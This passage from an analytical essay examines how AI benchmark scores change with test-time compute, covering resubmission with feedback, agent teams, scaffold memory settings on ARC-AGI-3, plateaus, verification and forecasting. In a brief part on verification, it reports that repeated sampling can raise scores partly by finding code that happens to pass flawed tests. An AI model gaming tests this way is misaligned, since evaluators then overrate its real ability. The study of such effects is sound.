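Correctness feedback changed the results most on HLE, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Without feedback, 98% of HLE runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer. With feedback, the share dropped to 46%, since being told an answer is wrong gives the model a reason to try another. Most of the gain on HLE took about a dozen submissions, so the higher figure describes a model that is told after each wrong answer that it is wrong. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. In the regressions, feedback had no reliable effect on whether runs eventually succeeded on the other three benchmarks, though on Terminal-Bench models needed 5 submissions to get most of their gain with feedback and 14 without.

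The researchers also asked whether a model solves more tasks when it uses a fixed number of tokens in one long run or in ten runs a tenth as long. They set the total to each benchmark's full budget and counted a task as solved if any of the runs solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
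| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Ten short runs easily beat one long run when each question needs only a short answer. When the model has to build its answer step by step, as in software work, a tenth of the budget may be too little to make progress, and splitting the budget helps only near the cap. The ten-run scores again assume that someone can recognise the right answer. Splitting helped newer models less, and on FrontierMath GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. This agrees with Brown's view that a single long chain of thought uses compute better, at least for recent models on hard mathematics.

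Splitting a budget among a few sessions may work better than spending it on one long session or many short ones. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents up to 100 million tokens on open-ended problems, where a solution can always improve a little. They rated the solutions with Elo, the rating system used in chess. At first, the agents improved faster by continuing a session than they would have by starting afresh, but later they improved more slowly. On a problem of packing irregular pieces into a rectangle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. A lead of 264 points means producing the better solution about 82% of the time.

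All these runs are isolated from one another. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents share their findings. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 played ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and posted what they learned to a common log. Teams of five solved 8.0% of the games, while taking the best of five independent agents gave 2.2%. The team used nearly twice as many tokens as five independent agents, but matching its score took 33 independent agents, which used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team.

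Teams of agents have an advantage because they can share partial progress. For example, if a game has two hard steps, agent A might need one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent B needs four and two. Each would take six hours alone. If they share discoveries, A solves the first step in one hour and B solves the second two hours later, so they finish in three. In one actual game, none of 64 solo runs reached the end, while teams of five finished 65% of the time. A single agent given the team's entire move budget did far worse than the team, so the extra budget alone doesn't explain the result.

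Park and colleagues also found limits to this. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, independent agents did better, because the communicating agents spent effort on coordination before they had much to share. Five agents sharing one agent's allowance of moves did worse than a single agent. The successes were concentrated in 4 of the 25 games. On Terminal-Bench, where an agent often can't tell whether a half-finished solution is any good, two communicating agents solved 60.7% of tasks, while at least one of two independent agents solved 62.4%. That comparison used only a handful of runs and favours the independent pair, since either agent's result could count.

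Several small teams of agents can do better than one large team. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 100 copies of a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, work for 12 hours on each of 12 long tasks. Ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tested both.

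Their explanation is a short formula. If the scores of independent attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts will score about

μ + σ√(2 ln N).

Working in a team raises μ. Making more attempts raises N, but the expected best score grows only with the square root of log N, so the hundredth attempt adds almost nothing. A single huge team has N = 1 and gets no benefit from luck, while ten teams of ten get most of the benefit of both teamwork and repeated attempts. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, one agent averaged 52.1, the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. The formula is only a rough guide because real scores are often far from normally distributed, but it correctly predicted whether teams or solo agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks.

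### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

Scores depend on more than the amount of compute. In the clearest example, GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3 while using less compute. The benchmark measures how few moves a player needs compared with people, and the model's official score was 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor result to how ARC Prize's scaffold handled memory. The scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and some brief notes. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the scaffold dropped the oldest moves as well.

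OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between moves and, when the history became too long, received a summary in place of the deleted part. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. If an evaluator had responded to the low score only by raising the budget, the model would have run for longer but still forgotten its earlier reasoning and the deleted history.

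OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, and ARC Prize used a plain scaffold to treat every company's model alike. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, nevertheless accepted the main point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to scaffolds built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even, but accepts this if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

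Evaluators should therefore report the protocol behind a performance curve as well as the budget: what the model remembers, how many answers it may submit, whether it is told when an answer is wrong, how several runs are combined, and which answer counts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much scores can depend on the protocol. It gives the newer model's results at each effort setting, both with the standard scaffold and with one that uses OpenAI's memory features.

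| Effort setting | Standard scaffold | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns show the same model playing the same games. With the standard scaffold, the score rises 45 points from low effort to maximum, and a reader who saw only this result would conclude that the model needs a lot of thinking to play well. With the memory features, the score barely changes, partly because it is already close to the highest possible score at low effort. ARC Prize now publishes both results on its leaderboard, each labelled with its scaffold.

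## Whether performance stops rising with more compute

Brown's third premise is that on some benchmarks, evaluators can no longer run a model until its score stops rising. He told No Priors that they could do this in 2022, because GPT-3 could do little more with $10 million than with $10. If they still could, curves would matter much less, because evaluators could publish each model's score at its plateau. GPT-6 Astra's curve with OpenAI's memory features did go flat, but near 100%, where the score had little room left to rise. If it had gone flat at 40%, the model would have stopped improving well short of the benchmark's maximum.

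A curve can look finished for three different reasons:

- A plateau is a flat stretch within the budgets somebody tried. On HealthBench, for example, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.
- A cut-off comes from the rules of the test, such as a token cap or a time limit. The curve ends there even if it was still rising, in which case AISI treats the last score as a lower bound.
- A ceiling belongs to the model and its scaffold. It is the score they would never exceed on any budget.

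Nobody can observe a performance ceiling directly. If a model fails all 1,000 independent attempts at a task, we can be about 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below 0.3%. But we can't tell whether that chance is zero or one in 2,000, and at one in 2,000 the model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts.

### Long runs that kept paying off

AISI's cybersecurity runs are the best evidence that performance levels off only at very large token budgets. The latest models scored higher with budgets above 100 million tokens than with 50 million. But if longer tasks need more tokens, with week-long work taking billions, every benchmark should have a plateau somewhere. If a benchmark's longest task takes an expert an hour, a good model's curve will flatten after some millions of tokens, because it has no longer tasks left to solve. The same model might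 still benefit from a billion tokens on harder tasks.

MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI and the nonprofit evaluator METR, has much longer tasks. A model must rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code and reproduce the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of these tasks in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. According to AISI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode and made progress that earlier models could not.

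The Decoder reported that one MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI limits each attempt on the benchmark's public leaderboard to 7 days and 10 billion tokens, so that run would have been stopped early. The original paper set no time limit but capped most attempts at 1 billion tokens. A model that fails on the leaderboard may therefore have run out of time or tokens. In the original results, Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs.

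These results show that very long runs can succeed, but not that scores are still climbing at a billion tokens. The models have also probably seen the original programs in training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they did seem to have memorized. Memorization probably doesn't explain most of the successes, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

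Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a simpler system for long runs called autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, keeps the edit if the result improved and discards it otherwise, then starts again. The loop can run for days, and its best result can never get worse. But improvement can still become slower and slower, as it did for the coding agents in *When Agents Slow Down*.

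EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) describes FrontierML, a newer benchmark that makes it possible to check whether performance levels off as budgets grow. Agents work on 21 long tasks with a 12-hour sandbox and $10, $50 or $200 for compute and data. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4, 52.4 and 58.8 at the three budgets. It gained 10.0 points per tenfold increase in budget over the first step and 10.6 over the second, so the curve did not flatten on a logarithmic axis. However, the curve has only three points, and the agents could use the money to train other models as well as to think for longer.

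### Two results in mathematics

Brown's favourite example of unused ability is the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. After checking the proof, OpenAI published a plot of how often its models solved the problem at different amounts of test-time compute. But the plot covers only one problem, which a model had already solved. A fair picture of what more compute can do in mathematics would include the problems that models made no progress on.

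The internal model found the disproof on what Brown calls a very low budget. His rough guess is that finding it with GPT-5.5 and a general scaffold would cost $1,000 to $100,000. He concludes that anyone willing to pay could have had the result before OpenAI did.

This is plausible, but the people who recovered the disproof from GPT-5.5 knew that one existed. Someone starting before it was found would have had to divide the budget between proving and disproving the conjecture, and would not have known when to give up. Erdős posed the question in geometry, but the key ideas came from algebraic number theory, so the scaffold's list of strategies would also have had to include that distant field.

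Brown also gives one reason why nobody tried. It makes little sense to pay to find a current model's ceiling when a new model arrives every two or three months and, he thinks, the cost of a result like this falls by a factor of 10 to 100 each time. Finding out what a model can do in six months takes six months, and by then the model is two or three generations old. Brown himself had not set up a run of several weeks when he spoke to No Priors.

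OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution used far more compute. Its 10,000 agents did about a hundred years of work in total. But this is a single data point, so it doesn't show whether performance had stopped rising. A thousand agents might have solved the problem too, or 5,000 might have failed. Each agent also used far fewer tokens than AISI allowed for a single cyber run. The result therefore supports the idea that adding agents can help at a very large scale, but it is little evidence of how long one agent can think productively.

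### Dates and Sudoku

Brown's two extreme examples, recalling Lincoln's date of birth and solving a Sudoku, show that whether performance stops rising depends heavily on the task. A little time to think helps slightly with dates, according to Brown, but performance soon reaches a real ceiling because the model doesn't contain the missing information. A search tool would remove this ceiling, so any ceiling must be attributed to the model and its scaffold together.

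Random guessing can solve any Sudoku in principle, but a puzzle with 51 blank cells has 9⁵¹ possible fillings, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸, and normally only one is right. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² times the age of the universe.

On a logarithmic axis, the curve for random guessing would stay near zero for about 47 tenfold increases in compute, then rise to almost 100% over the next two. Any evaluator who tested it would report a plateau at zero, although the ceiling is 100%. So the Sudoku example proves less than it seems to, because performance can keep improving in principle without anyone ever seeing it improve.

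An ordinary Sudoku program solves the same puzzle in a fraction of a second, because each number it enters rules out others. In practice, the deciding factor is whether partial work narrows the search. The Erdős scaffold is feasible because the model can list a few dozen sensible strategies and detect when one is making progress. It would be hopeless if the model had to write out random proofs.

Some measurements suggest how quickly the cost can grow when a task gets larger. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested open models of several sizes on arithmetic and algorithmic problems. The chance of a correct solution fell roughly exponentially with the size of the problem:

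P(correct) ≈ e^(−n/s),

where n is the size of the problem and s is a constant for each model. If attempts are independent and someone can recognise a right answer, the model needs about e^(n/s) attempts. A model that succeeds one time in 10 at a given size will succeed one time in 100 at twice the size and one time in 1,000 at three times the size. Larger models had a higher s, but it grew more slowly than the models did. These were small models by current standards, and they worked without tools. An agent that can write and run a program for the arithmetic would escape this particular limit. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a Microsoft study from 2025, had likewise found that the gains from extra compute differed between domains and shrank as tasks became more complex.

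### Finding a right answer and recognising it

Much of the disagreement about plateaus comes down to what happens when an answer is harder to check than a Sudoku grid.

In the classic demonstration, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown (a different researcher from Noam Brown), Juravsky and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that are now very old. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer was right. On the MATH benchmark, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried three ways of choosing one answer: taking the most common, taking the one a scoring model rated highest, and taking a vote weighted by those ratings. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

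So the same samples gave one curve that approached 100% and another, for voting, that had stopped at 41%. To see why voting stops improving, suppose a model gives the right answer to some problem 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. The right answer might win by luck with 10 samples, but with 10,000 the wrong one is practically certain to win. As the number of samples grows, the score settles at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

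A better selector can raise this limit, as the learned scoring function did for o1 on the AIME. In software, tests can select among attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt. When it made 250 attempts at each problem, at least one passed the tests for 56% of them.

Tests also give wrong results, and more attempts create more chances for this to happen. Bradley Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same code. In a set of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct. Repeated sampling can therefore raise the score partly by finding code that happens to pass the tests.

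Coverage can overstate what a model can solve when answers are short. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% coverage on MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Many MATH answers are small numbers, and grading checked only the final answer, so lucky guesses probably account for a good part of the increase. Luck helps much less on programming problems, and models from the same family solved none of those in 10,000 attempts at each.

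Recent models are better at judging work, but they are still far from reliable where no test exists. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one serious flaw. A model sees both versions and must choose the sounder one, and it gets credit only if it chooses correctly in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%.

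That test is generous because the model can compare two nearly identical texts. When models had to rate each design separately, every model's accuracy fell by 4 to 19 points, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Opus 5 was the best at 68.8%. A scaffold that produces 100 research plans and asks the model to rate them would depend on this weaker ability, and more plans would not help much if the ratings are often wrong. AISI's results across benchmarks fit this pattern, with the largest gains where agents can check their own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit.

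### Where extra compute does little, or harm

More reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks that elicit this effect. One task is to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange. The prompt also contains up to five irrelevant sentences, such as statements about probabilities, but the answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. In the transcripts, the reasoning often turned to the simple answer and then back to the distractions.

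DeepSeek's R1 did much worse, with accuracy falling from 70% to 30% when there were five distractions. But longer reasoning may not have caused that drop. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones, and a confused model may write more because it is confused. When they instead told R1 how much to think, the drop disappeared. Opus 4's drop appeared with both methods.

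In another task, models had to predict students' grades, and some of them moved from sensible assumptions to misleading clues when they reasoned for longer. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. Accuracy did not fall on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The models are from 2025, and the requested budgets were in the thousands of tokens, so the study doesn't show what happens at 100 million. It does show that a performance curve can go down, which was impossible under the scoring rule McFadyen and colleagues used. More recently, with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored half as much at low effort as it did without reasoning.

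FrontierCode, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition published on the same day as Brown's essay, seems to be another on which models score low even with extra compute. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran each model five times at every effort setting and reported results from the setting that worked best. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score of any model, at 13.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

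One of the tasks in FrontierCode suggests a reason. The benchmark measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a change, not only whether the code works. The task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, so running the program doesn't reveal the problem, but a maintainer would reject the code. Another attempt doesn't help a model that makes the same mistake every time and has no way to notice it.

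Still, this evidence covers only effort settings, and the developer chose how high those go. A scaffold with a separate reviewer for style might catch the mistake. The comparison between the two models is also at unequal token budgets, since GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter of the tokens that Opus 4.8 used.

The more common pattern is that extra compute helps every model but doesn't let a weak one catch up. Ebadian and colleagues plotted accuracy on Tampered ML against the tokens each model actually used. Every curve rose, with smaller gains towards the end, yet Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting matched or beat most other models at their best. (The highest score possible here may be well below 100%, because human reviewers judged only about 86% of the items valid. A plateau around there would belong to the benchmark.)

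FrontierML shows a similar pattern with compute measured in dollars. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 25.5 with $10 and 29.6 with $200, or about 3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, it would need roughly $20 million per task to reach the 45.4 that Opus 5.5 scored with $10. This extrapolation isn't a literal forecast, but it shows that performance can keep rising with compute too slowly to matter in practice.

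*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) makes the broadest claim that performance still plateaus at attainable amounts of compute. It groups published benchmark results into bands by the number of tokens used and averages the scores of the ten best models in each band. For models from every half-year, the averages flatten or fall beyond some number of tokens. But most of the benchmarks consist of questions with short answers, and the bands contain different models. If the models that use the most tokens are inefficient, the average will drop even if each of them would improve with more tokens. So this is weak evidence about how a single model's performance changes with a larger budget. The paper also found that the budget at which scores peak has generally grown over time, as Brown would expect.

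Ruiloba Portilla also estimates how far extra tokens can make up for less training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. The post gives the increase as 1.4 powers of ten, or 25 times, which doesn't match those figures. The tradeoff varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gained five times as much per extra token as its smaller counterpart on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on another benchmark.

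Brown said that the plateau is out of reach on some benchmarks, and that limited claim holds up well. It fits long tasks where a model can check its progress. It is not a safe assumption for medical advice, research judgement or code style, where the curves so far tend to flatten early or stay low.

### Training budgets and test budgets

Recent models can use a large amount of test-time compute and GPT-3 could not, which may be partly because of how much compute each model used per task during training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that can use extra compute only up to the amount used in training from models that keep improving beyond it, an ability Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

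If a laboratory trains a model by reinforcement learning on attempts of up to 100,000 tokens, the model will do better with 100,000 tokens than with 10,000. If it can extrapolate, it will keep improving at a million or even a billion tokens, although it never trained on attempts that long. Otherwise, it will do no better with a million tokens than with 100,000.

One freak training task could distort this definition, so Tillman uses a percentile. Let N be the amount of compute per task such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used N or less. Extrapolation is then any improvement beyond N with the same method. It has a ceiling, which is the multiple of N at which improvement stops, and a slope, which compares progress beyond N with progress before it. If f is the curve fitted to results below N, and C is some larger amount of compute, the slope is the number p for which

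score at C = f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)].

For instance, a model might score 60 at N and gain 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, it would score 80 at 100 × N. If it scores 70 instead, it has gained half the expected 20 points, so p is 0.5. If it still scores 60, p is zero.

Extrapolation affects whether evaluators can reach the plateau. A model that doesn't extrapolate plateaus near N, and its developer has already paid for a huge number of attempts of about that length, so testing to the plateau should be affordable. The plateau would be out of reach only if the model extrapolated a long way or N itself had become enormous. Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 stopped near their training limits, and that laboratories began to master extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. Mathematics and cybersecurity are the most likely fields,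 because small steps forward are easy to recognise there.

A developer could find out which kind of model it has with a fairly simple experiment. It knows N, so it could run the model at N, 10 × N and 100 × N, with the same scaffold, on tasks long enough to need the compute and hard enough to leave room for improvement. Outsiders, who don't know N, could look for a bend in the curve, but the curve may bend only because the benchmark lacks longer tasks. Testing a second model on the same tasks would help, since the benchmark can't be the cause if one curve flattens and the other keeps rising above it.

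Scaffolds make the results harder to interpret. The scaffold McFadyen and colleagues used kept summarising older text, so even a run of 30 million tokens consisted of much shorter stretches. Each stretch may have been well within the length the model practised in training. If the model also trained on long chains of such stretches, N is large and the run may involve no extrapolation. If it didn't, the scaffold may explain much of the result. Developers could clear this up by publishing N and the scaffold they used in training next to the curve.

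## Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

Evaluators who can't run a model for a month could run it for a day and estimate the month-long result. Brown suggested this on the No Priors podcast when asked what to do about tests that take too long or cost too much. Brown said that scores don't jump suddenly, so evaluators can see how steeply they rise over the first 100 million tokens and project from there. He added that little research exists on this and that it would make a good academic paper. If such projections work, a laboratory could publish a performance curve extending well past the amount of compute it paid for.

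### Two shapes through the same points

Any projection has to assume a shape for the curve. The simplest is log-linear:

S(t) = a + b log₂(t),

where t is the budget and b is the number of points gained per doubling. AISI found roughly this pattern on its cybersecurity tasks in March 2026. Its illustration was a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, or 5.4 points per doubling. Such a line can hold only over a limited range, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. This one would hit zero at about 1 million tokens and 100% at about 400 billion.

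A log-sigmoid curve stays within limits:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β).

Smax is the maximum the curve approaches, tmid is the budget at which it reaches half that maximum, and β controls how sharply it rises. On a logarithmic axis, the curve looks like a stretched S, with gains that grow at first and then shrink.

Unfortunately, the middle of an S-curve is almost straight. Between 25% and 75% of its maximum, Smax, a log-sigmoid curve differs from a straight line by no more than 2.5% of Smax. That stretch covers a ninefold range of budgets if β is 1, and an 81-fold one if β is 0.5.

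Suppose a model scores 20% with 1 million tokens and 40% with 10 million. A log-linear curve fits both scores exactly, and so does a log-sigmoid curve with any maximum above 40%.

| Budget (tokens) | Log-linear | Log-sigmoid, maximum 50% | Log-sigmoid, maximum 80% | Log-sigmoid, maximum 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 million | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 100 million | 60% | 48% | 60% | 64% |
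| 1 billion | 80% | just under 50% | 72% | 83% |

An S-curve with a maximum of 100% gives a more optimistic projection than the log-linear one, because both measurements lie on its lower half and the steepest part is still to come.

Running some tests at large budgets may be the cheapest way to find out whether a curve bends, because extra runs at the small budgets don't help much. For 500 runs of up to 10 million tokens each, the log-linear curve predicts 50 successes between 1 and 3.2 million tokens and another 50 between 3.2 and 10 million. The log-sigmoid curve with a maximum of 50% predicts 55 and 45, a difference that could easily be luck. At 100 million tokens the two curves differ by 12 points, and far fewer runs would tell them apart.

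### The EdgeBench curves

The main evidence for the log-sigmoid shape comes from Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeBench*, a study from ByteDance's Seed research group. They ran five models on 134 long tasks, including scientific data analysis, software engineering, theorem proving and games. Each model made three 12-hour attempts at every task. It could submit work repeatedly, get feedback from a hidden grader and improve on it, and its score at any moment was the best so far. Averaged over all the tasks, the five curves matched log-sigmoids with a mean R² of 0.998. (R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the fitted curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.)

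That number is less decisive than it looks, because almost any smooth line fits a steadily rising curve well. Across all the fits, the typical error was 0.39 points for the log-sigmoid and 0.72 for a log-linear curve, which has one fewer parameter to adjust. If the same ratio holds for the 12-hour curves, a log-linear fit would have an R² of about 0.993. Three other S-shaped formulas had errors of about 0.40, so the data favour a bend but give little evidence about which kind.

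The published scores show the bend directly. Under a log-linear curve, the last three columns would be equal for each model.

| Model | Score at 2 hours | Score at 12 hours | Gain, 2 to 4 hours | Gain, 4 to 8 hours | Gain, 6 to 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
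| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Four of the models slow down. GLM-5.1 doesn't, and over this stretch a log-linear curve describes it very well.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a reason for the shape. They treat a task as many small pieces of score, where each solved piece helps the agent solve related ones. Progress is then slow at the start, when there is little to build on, and slow again near the end, when little is left. If x is the share already solved,

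dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x),

and the solution of this equation is the log-sigmoid. Time enters as a logarithm because they assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching.

This is plausible for a single large task. For the average of many tasks, the derivation also assumes that most of them reach their halfway points at about the same time and progress at similar speeds. A benchmark that mixes one-hour tasks with one-month tasks would violate that assumption, and the researchers list this among the ways their law can fail. They also caution that Smax describes the range they fitted and may not be an absolute ceiling.

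### Does GPT-5.4 ever catch up?

EdgeBench compares Brown's two models at equal running times. GPT-5.5 leads by 7 points after two hours and by 9 after twelve. GPT-5.4 scores 39.3 after twelve hours, and GPT-5.5 reaches that score in less than three. Log-sigmoid curves fitted to the published scores and extended back to one hour give about 31 for GPT-5.5 and 25 for GPT-5.4.

Extending the curves to longer runs is much riskier. One log-sigmoid passes through GPT-5.4's scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours, and another through its scores at 2, 6 and 12 hours. Both come within a point of all six scores published for the model. But the first levels off at 55 and the second at 44, and at 120 hours they predict 49 and 43.

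The same two choices of points give GPT-5.5 a maximum of 56 or 60. In one version, the models have practically the same ceiling and GPT-5.4 only takes longer to approach it. In the other, GPT-5.4 never quite reaches what GPT-5.5 scored in six hours. McFadyen and colleagues drew the same distinction between efficiency and reach, but twelve hours of EdgeBench scores aren't enough to tell whether GPT-5.4 is only slower or has a lower ceiling. GPT-5.4's service was also less available in the second half of the experiment, so its late scores, which determine the estimated ceiling, may be too low.

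### Single tasks and single runs

A smooth average can hide very uneven progress on individual tasks. On one EdgeBench task, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, when the agent focused on one weak component after its broader changes had stopped helping. A projection from the first four hours would probably have missed that jump.

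More time doesn't always help on a single task, either. *TML-Bench* (2026) gave models 4, 10 and 20 minutes for data-science competitions. In 17 of the 40 model-competition pairs, the median score got worse at least once with more time, although the average over all 40 pairs rose. Each median came from only five runs, so many of the drops may be noise. EdgeBench's curves could not have shown such drops, because each agent keeps its best score.

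The most direct test of forecasting a single run comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They collected progress curves of AI research agents from public sources, showed a forecaster the first 5% to 20% of a run and asked for the rest. Their measure of skill is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of assuming no further change).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that does worse than repeating the last score has a negative skill. Claude Opus 5 got −0.05, GPT-5.6 Sol −0.11, and a statistical method for extending learning curves −0.08, all indistinguishable from zero. The agents' scores rose in steps separated by long flat stretches, and the models kept predicting gains that didn't come. Also giving GPT-5.6 Sol the task description and the run's configuration raised its error by 27%.

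Forecasts improved when Zhao and colleagues pooled several runs of the same task. Given the first 20% of every run, both language models predicted the median final score with errors about a third smaller than if they had assumed no change. A simple statistical baseline did equally well. The language models were better at ranking tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. That could help a laboratory decide where to spend its next $10,000, but it falls far short of predicting a benchmark score to within a few points.

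### Forecasts of benchmark averages

Averages should be easier to predict. Zhu and colleagues fitted each model's average curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the held-out remainder of the 12 hours, with a typical error below 1 point for every model. But this forecast less than doubles the budget, which left little room for error. A straight line on a logarithmic axis, drawn through each model's scores at 2 and 6 hours, misses the 12-hour score by 0.1 to 2.5 points. Assuming no improvement after 6 hours misses it by 2.0 to 4.5 points.

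The researchers also ran some models for 28 and 72 hours, and log-sigmoids fitted those curves well too, with an R² of at least 0.993. But those fits used the whole curve, so they don't show that anyone could have predicted hour 72 from hour 12. The 72-hour runs covered only 18 tasks and two models.

The projection Brown suggests depends on where the tester measures the slope. The coding agents that Liu and colleagues tested improved more slowly in long sessions. The researchers compared them with repeated independent attempts. The best of n attempts beats the best of m with odds of n to m, a lead of 400 log₁₀(n/m) Elo points, so independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, every agent had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets, so a projection from the agents' faster early progress would have been too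 high. A projection would also be too high for a model that stops improving at its training budget.

Measuring the slope at the end of the curve avoids some of this, but the measurement is noisy. McFadyen and colleagues converted the points gained over the last doubling of the budget to a rate per tenfold increase, and counted a curve as still rising if that rate was at least 1 point. The curves were still rising for all six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the capture-the-flag exercises. On FrontierMath, each curve rests on just 60 runs, so one lucky success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points. That is a rate of 5.5 points per tenfold increase, which is enough for an otherwise flat curve to count as rising.

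A forecaster also needs to know why a slope is flat, because the slope alone doesn't distinguish a stuck model from one that has nearly finished the task. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models had both levelled off. The oldest was probably stuck, while the newest had already completed most of the attack.

### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Performance is easier to predict when the attempts are repeated and independent. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To forecast a benchmark score for large k, an evaluator needs to know how p varies across tasks, and especially how many tasks have a very small p.

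Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested several prediction methods against 10,000 real attempts per problem. The usual method fits a power law, like those in *Large Language Monkeys*, to a small number of attempts. It tends to fail because the early trend depends mostly on moderately hard problems and the later trend on the hardest ones. Kazdan and colleagues instead assumed that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, and gave more of the attempts to the problems that looked hardest. Their forecasts came much closer to the real results.

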